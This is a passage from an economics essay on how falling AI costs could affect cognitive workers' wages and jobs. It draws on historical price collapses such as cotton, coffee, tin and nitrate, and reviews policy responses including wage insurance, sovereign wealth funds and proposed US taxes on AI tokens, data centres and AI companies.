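| Third year | $0.50 | $100 | $100.50 |

The price drops by 70 per cent in the first year, 30 per cent in the second and 4 per cent in the third. The report can't cost less than $100, a fifth of the original price, however cheap the machine becomes.

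By then, nearly all the remaining savings are in checking. If a machine can screen the drafts and pass one in ten to a person, the cost of human checking falls to an average of $10 a report. If a machine can do all the checking, that cost disappears and the price can again fall tenfold a year.

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both systems may have the same blind spots. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 reports contain a serious error. An independent checker who misses one error in ten lets five bad reports through. A checker trained on the same data as the AI that wrote the reports might miss most of the 50.

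Companies may also stop checking too early. Suppose one report in 50 contains an error that costs $10,000, and a $100 check catches every error. The check saves an average of $200 a report. But if three-quarters of the loss falls on outsiders who relied on the report, the company saves only $50 and has no reason to pay for the check. Holding the company liable for the full loss would make the check worth paying for and keep the checker employed.

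It is hard to say how long checkers would stay scarce. People learn to check reports by writing them, so if companies hire fewer beginners now, there will be fewer experienced checkers in ten years, which should raise their pay. But each correction an expert makes can also help train a model to do the checking. The weavers' experience suggests that the second effect will eventually outweigh the first, because when workers are highly paid, even a mediocre machine that can replace them is worth building.

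### Demand for the finished work

Cheaper reports can mean more work for people if demand for reports rises enough. In the example, the price of a report falls to about a fifth. At an elasticity of 1.5, buyers want 11 times as many reports, and spending on human time more than doubles, although all of it now goes on checking. At an elasticity of 0.5, spending on human time falls by more than half. Early estimates of the elasticity for machine cognitive work are just above 1, which implies that this spending would rise by less than a fifth.

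In theory, partly automated checking would be even better for human workers. If a person checks one report in ten and each report costs about $11, an elasticity of 1.5 implies about 300 times as many reports and six times as much spending on human time as at the start. But people probably wouldn't read that many market reports. Demand for light and cotton cloth also became saturated, and demand for analysis may reach its limit sooner because readers have limited time. Demand for software could have a higher limit because a program can be useful without anyone reading it.

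Once machines do all the drafting and checking, no elasticity of demand is high enough to preserve human jobs in that work, and people look less likely to keep a lasting share of it than they did in cotton mills.

### Where displaced people could go

Prussian farm labourers and the young American women shut out of telephone exchanges could move into other work that was growing. Cognitive work is harder to leave because it is part of nearly every industry. A bookkeeper who retrains as a paralegal, for example, may soon face competition from machines there too. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) cites official figures showing that more than 100 million Americans have knowledge-based jobs.

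The amounts of money are also much larger than they were for lighting, since wages make up about half of American national income. If cognitive workers earned 60 per cent of all wages and their pay fell by a quarter, they would lose 7.5 per cent of national income to buyers and machine owners.

Workers can't spread this risk as owners of goods can. A farmer could sell his horses, even at half price, and New Bedford's whaling families could put their money into railways. An analyst can't sell her training to someone else, or divide it among ten occupations as an investor divides money among ten companies. She also can't wait for a better price, as a nitrate company could by storing what it had not sold, because she can't save unsold hours of work to sell later.

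The most hopeful argument is that people will move into work where buyers value the person as well as the result, such as teaching, care and hospitality. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls this the relational sector. When machines make ordinary goods cheap, people spend the money they save on different things. About 40 per cent of American workers were in farming in 1900 and less than 2 per cent are now, because people can only eat so much. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

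Imas also ran experiments in which people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21 per cent more. This suggests that people value human origin in art, where originality matters a lot. It is weak evidence on whether parents would pay ten times as much for a human tutor. Rich households buy human teaching now partly because the machine alternative has been poor. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI system were as skilled as the world's best, knew them perfectly and was always available.

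Demand for human company will probably keep many people in work, but moving into that work could still mean a large pay cut. Displaced spinners who took up weaving helped push down weavers' earnings, and displaced analysts could do the same to the pay of tutors and carers. Imas expects the argument to hold best in rich countries. A call-centre worker in Manila who serves customers in Chicago by phone can't easily switch to serving them in person.

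### What stays scarce

When one input becomes cheap, something else limits production and earns the rent. For AI, the limits are currently chips, memory and grid connections. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, expect computing power to earn very high returns until companies have built enough of it, which may take a long time. It would then earn the same as other capital, and rent would move to things nobody can make more of, such as land and certain minerals.

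Catalini and colleagues expect some rent to go to firms with reliable data for testing AI and to firms that can insure its results. An insurer that can tell good AI work from bad could charge for taking on the risk. Workers collect rent only if their own time is also scarce, and much of the disagreement about future wages is over whether it will be.

### A fast price fall and slow institutions

The inflation-adjusted price of coarse cotton yarn fell by about 3.5 per cent a year for over forty years, while the price of reaching a given score on an AI test falls by about 92 per cent in one year. The speed of the decline matters because occupations usually shrink as people retire and nobody replaces them. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, retirement removes half of an occupation in 20 years but only an eighth in five. The occupation could therefore halve in 20 years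 without dismissals, but halving it in five would require another three-eighths of the original workers to leave by choice or be dismissed.

AI can also help improve AI, whereas cheap yarn did nothing to improve spinning machines. Genewein and colleagues describe a loop in which AI speeds up research that produces better or cheaper AI, which speeds up research further. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. They don't claim to know when that would happen.

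Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take this possibility seriously but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. AI systems have proved hard theorems and translated large programs between programming languages. But when Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. AI research needs both kinds of work, so AI can speed it up a good deal but can't do it alone.

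Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but they think the pace will depend more on people and organisations than on the models. They disagree with AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove all obstacles, and with people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They think the next step is to ask how to make trials faster. Such obstacles do slow AI's effects, but workers can't count on them lasting.

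Legal liability has strongly limited automation in radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI models were beating them on some tests. Yet Garicano (2025) reports in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* that demand for radiologists and their pay are at record highs. He attributes this to the variety of real cases and to liability, which keep a person involved in every case.

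Physical and other unautomated tasks slow projects down even where nobody objects to AI. If machines eliminate six hours of a ten-hour project, it still takes four hours, however fast the machines become. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these remaining tasks weak links. They estimate that 87 per cent of productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had improved but taken over no new tasks after 1950.

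In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but only around 2060. These dates are not very reliable, partly because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. The weak-links argument is more convincing. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which one to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts this argument and expects little extra growth in the medium term.

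Modest growth for the whole economy doesn't protect every worker, though, because weak links protect only the people who do the remaining tasks. Liability and physical work slow AI down in hospitals and on building sites, but hardly at all in the online market for short freelance texts.

### Why economic models disagree about wages

In Ide and Talamàs's model, people differ in how many problems they can solve. Those who know less do routine work and pass the hard problems to those who know more. Autonomous AI can work on problems alone as well as give advice, while non-autonomous AI can only advise a person. In one of their illustrations, AI can solve 85 per cent of problems, and advising on a problem takes half as long as attempting one. Suppose that each solved problem is worth $100 and that everyone attempts one a day:

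1. A beginner who can solve 20 per cent of problems alone solves 85 per cent with AI's advice, so her output is worth $85 a day.
2. She needs advice on 80 per cent of her problems, which takes 0.4 days of AI time.
3. If AI is autonomous, a day of its time costs $85, because it could earn that by working alone. The advice costs her $34, and she keeps $51.
4. If AI can only advise, there is more of it than people can use, so it is free. She keeps the full $85.
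5. An expert who can solve 98 per cent of problems can supervise about 13 autonomous agents. Each brings in $13 a day more than it costs, so she earns about $173.

Autonomous AI favours experts and leads to higher total output than non-autonomous AI, which favours beginners. A person who knows exactly as much as an autonomous AI always loses when it arrives. Less capable autonomous AI can also hurt beginners, because it competes with them and takes up the best experts' time.

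These wages depend on there always being another problem for AI to work on, an assumption Garicano drops. If there is more computing power than there are problems, autonomous AI becomes free and everyone with less knowledge than the AI loses their job. Income goes to whoever controls the problems, such as a firm with many customers. Entrepreneurs can prevent this by turning vague needs into tasks that AI can attempt and someone can check, provided the preparation costs less than the result is worth. In the example, if preparing a task costs $30, a day of AI time is still worth $55 and people keep some value because they save AI time. If preparing a task costs more than $85, nobody prepares new ones.

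Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. A wage then can't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. Output keeps growing but wages don't keep pace, so labour's share of income approaches zero. For example, if national income rose tenfold while total wages stayed the same, a labour share of one half would fall to a twentieth.

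Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AI, because they could always set up a zone without it and produce what they used to. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* similarly argues that wages will probably rise, but accepts that they could fall to zero. Restrepo's result holds if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. It fails if people also need land or energy, because the AI-free zone would have to outbid AI companies for those inputs. Horses had this problem because tractors didn't make horse feed cheap enough.

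Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. Their model economy starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker, and machines do 61 per cent of tasks. Workers are scarce in the remaining tasks, so each earns far more than a unit of capital. If machines take over more than 82 per cent of tasks and nobody adds capital, workers are no longer scarce in the few tasks left, and the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns, about a third of the starting wage. With twice as much capital, this happens only at 90 per cent. They simulate four scenarios, two of which end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can.

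| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | They grow roughly in line with output, at about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
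| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The models' wage predictions depend mainly on their assumption about how many tasks, if any, will always be too complex for machines. Restrepo's conclusion is more optimistic partly because he compares the future with an economy where people are the only input. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is also no lower than it would be with no automation, but it is much lower than today's wage, which is high because people already work alongside a lot of capital.

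Korinek and Suh also add a resource in fixed supply that receives a tenth of income. Wages then peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labor stops being scarce after 25. But if society chooses to reserve enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. So far, American base salaries have moved in much the same way in exposed and less exposed occupations. That would fit the early years of any of the four scenarios, so nobody can yet tell from pay which one is under way.

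## Which losses call for public action, and what has worked

No government can compensate everyone who loses money in a price collapse. Public action makes the most sense when a loss is large for the people who bear it, concentrated in a small part of the population, impossible to insure against, and hard to escape by moving to other work. It also makes sense when a loss threatens the revenue that pays for public services, because that harms people who never worked in the affected trade.

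### Who passes the test

| Who loses | Large and concentrated? | Could they insure? | Can they move? | Case for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers who lose their jobs | Yes | Hardly | Often only to lower pay | Strong |
| Young people who can't enter an occupation | Less so | No | Usually | Weaker, unless other openings shrink too |
| Governments that rely on wage taxes | Possibly | By saving | By changing taxes, slowly | Strong if revenue falls |
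| Countries that export office services | Possibly | By saving | Slowly | Strong, but with little money at home |
| Investors and lenders | Large | Yes, by spreading their money | Mostly | Weak, unless banks fail |

The Hamilton Project (2023) estimates that an American who loses a long-held job earns 15 to 25 per cent less a year for the rest of her working life, a total loss of about $220,000. IZA World of Labor's *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?* describes this risk as often poorly insured. Most countries require severance pay, but it gives someone who finds an equally good job the next day as much as someone who never works again. Private insurers would struggle to offer better cover, because people who expected to lose their jobs would be the most likely to buy it, and AI could cause thousands of claims in the same year.

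Young people have not yet spent 20 years learning a skill, so they have less to lose. The case for helping them is stronger if they borrowed to train for an occupation that then stopped hiring, or if most other occupations are hiring less too.

Governments depend heavily on wage taxes. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. If a country earns $60 in wages taxed at 25 per cent and $40 in capital income taxed at 12.5 per cent, its government collects $20. If $10 moves from wages to capital, it collects $18.75, or about 6 per cent less. Economic growth of 7 per cent would replace the lost revenue, so the danger is real, but revenue would fall much more slowly than it did when Chile lost its nitrate income.

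A larger shift would be harder to offset. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing tokens, reproduces a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of national income:

(1 − k) / (1 + h(1 − k))

Here k is capital's share of income and h measures how strongly the taxed labour base responds to the tax. If h is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent when capital receives 40 per cent of income, and 18 per cent when capital receives 80 per cent. American governments at all levels collect roughly a quarter of national income, so labour taxes could not fund them in the second case. The Centre for Future Generations' *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* asks the European Union to test its tax and welfare systems against a scenario in which half of knowledge work becomes automatable within three to five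 years.

Countries such as India and the Philippines could lose wages and export income together. If a bank in Chicago replaces a Manila call centre with an American AI system, the profit arises in the United States, where the Philippine government can't tax it.

Investors and lenders differ from these groups because they chose the risk, expected a return for taking it, and could have spread their money over many companies. A data centre can still be used after its owner goes bankrupt, so a bailout would protect the owner's wealth without saving anything useful. It would also encourage lenders to take the same risk again. The exception is a failure that spreads to banks and people's savings. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports that a handful of large companies with AI businesses make up more than 40 per cent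 of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of American shares, so many pension savers are exposed without having chosen to bet on AI. Governments can protect deposits and payments without protecting shareholders.

### Growth and ordinary welfare

Some economists think AI needs no special policies. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, favours changes that would be useful whatever AI does, including better unemployment insurance and better tax treatment of training. Earlier price collapses made countries richer overall, so there should be money to help the people who lose out. Ordinary benefits go to anyone who loses a job, so nobody has to prove that AI was the cause. A bookkeeper whose employer goes bankrupt needs as much help as one whose employer buys an AI system. The Congressional Research Service had found no evidence by July 2026 that AI had caused widespread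 disruption in the labour market. Cato Institute (2026) also rejects the claim that AI and the tax system are eroding labour's share of income.

The point about causes is convincing and counts against reserving benefits for people harmed by AI. But American unemployment insurance normally lasts at most about six months, while the losses the Hamilton Project describes last for decades. The insurance also excludes most freelancers, who were among the first to lose income to AI. And ordinary welfare may not expand when people need it. Parliament cut British poor relief in 1834, when the counties that had lost hand spinning depended on it.

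### Propping up prices

In 1906 Brazil harvested about 20 million bags of coffee, more than the world drank in a year. The state of São Paulo borrowed abroad and bought about 8 million bags to support the price. Later harvests were smaller, the price recovered, and the state sold its stock without a loss.

This success encouraged Brazil to support the price permanently in the 1920s. Its growers planted more trees, and so did growers in Colombia, who benefited from the high price without helping to pay for it. After the price collapsed in 1929, the Brazilian government bought the surplus and destroyed it, about 78 million bags by 1944, or roughly three years of world consumption. The economist Celso Furtado later argued that the purchases kept up incomes and helped Brazil recover early from the Depression. He was probably right, but the government could have paid people to do something more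 useful than grow coffee that it would destroy.

The International Tin Council, an organisation of producing and consuming countries, bought tin whenever the price fell too low. By the 1980s aluminium was replacing tin-plated steel in drinks cans, and Brazil, which had not joined, was expanding its mines. The council kept buying, partly on credit, until it ran out of money in October 1985. The London Metal Exchange stopped trading tin, and the price roughly halved within six months. Banks and brokers sued the member governments, but the House of Lords ruled that the governments weren't liable, and the creditors settled for £182.5 million. Bolivia's state mining company dismissed more than 20,000 miners, although an austerity programme begun shortly before the crash may have contributed.

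São Paulo's first coffee purchase worked because the fall in price was temporary. Tin's problem was permanent, and keeping its price high made aluminium more attractive. A legal minimum fee for human translation would also give clients another reason to use a machine. Europe's grain tariffs lasted longer because governments controlled the border, but bread buyers paid for them.

### Buying producers out

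From the 1930s the US government limited how much tobacco each farm could sell, which kept the price up. The right to sell a certain amount, called a quota, became a valuable asset that owners could rent to growers. In 2004 Congress ended the system and bought out the quotas. Owners received $7 for each pound of quota and growers received $3, spread over ten years. Tobacco manufacturers and importers paid for the buyout, which cost about $9.6 billion.

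Tobacco prices fell by about a fifth in the first year without quotas. The number of farms growing tobacco dropped from about 57,000 in 2002 to 16,000 in 2007, but the remaining farms were bigger, and output was only about a tenth lower. The buyout let small growers leave with some money without paying anyone to keep producing, which the coffee and tin schemes could not do. However, most of the money went to quota owners, whether or not they farmed, and hired farm workers got nothing.

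A similar buyout would be difficult for cognitive work because workers such as bookkeepers don't hold registered quotas that a government could buy. If a government paid $50,000 to each of a million bookkeepers and a tenth of them later lost their jobs, it would have spent $500,000 for each one who did. A buyout could suit licensed occupations better, if the licences have a market price and the government decides to abolish them.

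### Retraining and wage insurance

The longest American experiment in helping displaced workers is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for training and extended unemployment benefits for people who lost their jobs because of imports. *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Dolfin and Schochet, 2012) compared participants with similar manufacturing workers who were not eligible. It put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant over four years, mainly because participants earned less than the comparison group. Participants bore half of that cost. But many finished their training during the recession of 2008–09, by which time the comparison workers had already had time to find jobs. The estimate also left out any benefit from making free trade politically easier.

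Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used a better comparison. The government assigned applications more or less at random to investigators, some of whom approved more than others, so similar workers had different chances of getting help. Workers who got help gave up about $10,000 of income while training but had earned about $50,000 more after ten years, roughly what their training and extended benefits cost the government. By the tenth year, their annual earnings were no higher than those of similar workers who didn't get help. Hyman attributes this to their new skills becoming obsolete. AI could make new office skills obsolete even sooner.

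Workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead. If their new job paid less than the old one, the government paid up to half the difference for up to two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, followed 76,500 people and compared those displaced just before and just after turning 50. They made the same comparison among workers whose applications the government had rejected, because other benefits also change at 50.

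Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Over four years they earned $18,000 (26 per cent) more, not counting the insurance payments. Most of the gain came from finding work sooner, and Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people settled for worse jobs. Extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits more than covered the program's cost.

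This is the best result for any of the worker programmes, but schemes abroad did less well. A Canadian trial required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and a German scheme made them apply before starting the new job, so few people used either. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) warns that employers might offer lower wages if many applicants had a subsidy.

Wage insurance gets people back to work, but two years of payments replace little of a lasting drop in pay. A worker who goes from $60,000 to $48,000 a year gets $6,000 a year, or $12,000 in total. If the gap lasts 15 years, she loses $180,000.

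### Saving a windfall

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent and puts the state's net oil income into a fund that invests only abroad. Parliament created the fund in 1990, and at the end of 2024 it held 19.7 trillion kroner ($1.7 trillion), or about 3.5 million kroner for each Norwegian. Since 2017 the government has aimed to spend no more than about 3 per cent of the fund a year on average. When the oil price fell from over $100 a barrel in 2014 to under $30 in early 2016, tens of thousands of oil workers lost their jobs, but the government drew on the fund instead of cutting services. Norway had advantages that are hard to copy, including a small population and a state that was already capable before oil was found.

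Chile had learned from its nitrate collapse when it set up its modern copper fund in 2007. Each year independent experts estimate the long-run price of copper, and the government bases its spending on what it would earn at that price. In 2008 protesters burned an effigy of the finance minister, Andrés Velasco, because he refused to spend more of the boom's income. The copper price then fell by about two-thirds in six months. In 2009 Chile withdrew about $9 billion, nearly half the fund, and could pay for a large stimulus without borrowing heavily.

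The price of copper recovered, so the fund has never had to cope with a permanent fall. Large withdrawals during the pandemic reduced it from about $12 billion at the end of 2019 to $2.5 billion two years later. A fund like this gives a government time to change its taxes. Botswana's might have done so, but the government spent most of it first. Norway's is large enough to provide income indefinitely.

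But a savings fund needs a windfall, and governments have so far collected little from AI. Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. Five technology companies with large profits, including Nvidia, received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

### Proposals to tax AI

Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes several American plans from the summer of 2026. None had become law by early December, and bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

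| Plan | Sponsor | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10044 | Greg Casar | Tax tokens or AI revenue |
| H.R. 10102 | Andrea Salinas | Tax data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour |
| S. 5054 | Mark Warner | Stop data centres deducting their full investment cost in the first year |
| Draft proposal | Ron Wyden | End several tax breaks for data centres and tax their gross receipts |
| S. 4825 | Bernie Sanders | Take half of AI companies' shares |

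Casar's plan loosely resembles the machine tax that a booklet proposed in 1780. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, explains that large AI companies would pay 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5 per cent, and the money would create jobs in fields such as child care and housing construction. But unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, so the rates could go up when AI companies may be in trouble too. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes a critic who doubts that officials could identify a single token, a problem that taxing revenue avoids.

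Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, would tax the tokens households use but not those businesses use. Suppose a law firm can have a document checked by AI for $100 or by another method for $105. A 10 per cent tax raises the price of the AI check to $110, so the firm chooses the other method. The country wastes $5 of resources and the treasury collects nothing. Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect taxes on consumption to replace taxes on labour as wages shrink. The United States has no national value-added tax that could do this.

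Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, supports a tax on computing power, or compute, as a way to slow automation. Korinek and Lockwood object that it would discourage investment. They would use it mainly in a distant future in which AI systems consume much of what the economy produces for their own purposes. In their simplest model of that future, the best tax on such systems' capital is about 4 per cent a year. The Tax Foundation warns that even ending tax breaks for American data centres could drive investment abroad.

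Other economists prefer to tax capital income in general. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that politicians are choosing between AI taxes before deciding what the taxes are for. They favour broad reform of capital taxation because much of the gain from AI will probably go to owners of capital. The main difficulty is that capital can move abroad, so many such taxes would probably need international cooperation, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) makes a case for a tax on AI itself, but only once office workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs.

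### A tax on something that keeps getting cheaper

Chile taxed nitrate while a substitute was causing its price to collapse, and it kept the tax too long because it needed the money. A government could make the same mistake with a tax on AI tokens, whether it sets the tax as a percentage or a fixed amount.

The revenue from a percentage tax depends on how much buyers spend. British spending on light per person fell during the twentieth century even though use rose sharply, so revenue per person from such a tax on lighting would have fallen too. Current estimates of elasticity suggest that spending on tokens should grow as they get cheaper, but far more slowly than use.

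A 3 per cent tax on AI revenue would also raise little compared with taxes on labour, which provide about $3.9 trillion of the about $5.2 trillion in federal revenue each year. Replacing 1 per cent of that $3.9 trillion would require $1.3 trillion of AI revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

A fixed tax per token becomes a larger share of the price as the price falls. If a million tokens cost $1, a tax of 2 cents is 2 per cent of the price. If the price halves every year, the same 2 cents is 64 per cent after five years. Buyers would have good reason to run free models on their own machines or send the work abroad, just as a high nitrate duty made synthetic fertiliser more attractive.

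Salinas's tax on electricity is safer in this respect because it does not depend on the price of tokens. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, enough for some local projects but not for a welfare system. Norway's method of taxing profits is better for raising larger sums because it collects most where rent is highest. Consumption taxes are also less exposed to token prices. If a household saves $100 on accounting and spends it on restaurant meals, the government can still tax the $100. But they take a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones, unless the government returns some of the money to poor households.

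### Public shares in AI companies

Sanders wants the public to own half of the leading AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax in shares, which would go into a fund. A seven-member board would use the shares to vote on company decisions. Each year the government could spend an amount equal to 5 per cent of the fund's value, which Sanders expects to be about $1,000 per person at first.

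The bill forbids the fund to sell shares, so the money has to come from dividends. LPE Project puts the public stake at about $7 trillion, and 5 per cent of that is $350 billion a year. Since other shareholders own the remaining half, the companies, several of which make no profit, would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total.

American Action Forum objects that a government with a stake in today's leading companies would protect them from new competitors. Owners would probably also challenge the tax in court as an unconstitutional seizure of property. LPE Project replies that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, but the shells, unlike a stake in a company, gave the state no control over a business.

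Milder versions have support from the industry and the White House. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and SiliconANGLE (2026) relays reports that the company might donate shares to the government. President Trump has spoken of making the public "a partner", but by July the White House had published no details.

Korinek and Lockwood favor public shareholdings because they pay most if AI succeeds and revenue from wage taxes shrinks. This is a good argument for owning shares in general, but a weaker one for owning only AI companies, because innovators have usually kept a small part of what their inventions saved, and much of the profit from AI now goes to chipmakers. Norway spreads its money over thousands of companies and avoids its own oil industry. A fund with a wide range of shares would gain no matter who ends up with the profits, though the government would have to find the money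 to buy them.

### Wage insurance and transfers between countries

Hyman and colleagues suggest wage insurance as a response to job losses from AI. The old American scheme, part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, excluded people whose new job paid more than about $50,000 a year, so it would need changes to fit office workers. Congress let the program lapse for new applicants in July 2022, and none of the AI bills that Osmonbekov describes would revive its wage insurance.

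Helping countries that export services is harder. The Philippines began charging its 12 per cent value-added tax on foreign digital services in 2025, so it can tax AI that Filipinos buy, but not AI that an American bank buys instead of hiring Filipinos. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) examines which taxes can still reach AI profits when foreigners own the technology. Any solution also has to withstand diplomatic pressure. Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after the United States broke off trade talks over it.

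Another idea is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. AI companies would promise to give away part of any profit above a very high threshold, and the money could go to people in any country. The promise costs companies little while their profits are far below the threshold, but it also pays nothing until they pass it, and a Philippine call centre could close long before then. No treaty requires companies to make this promise.

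From 1975 to 2000 the European Community ran a scheme called Stabex that compensated African, Caribbean and Pacific countries when their earnings from farm exports fell. When coffee and cocoa prices dropped around 1980, claims far exceeded the budget, and the scheme paid only about half of what countries were due. A similar fund for exports lost to AI could also run short if India, the Philippines and other service exporters all lost customers in the same few years.
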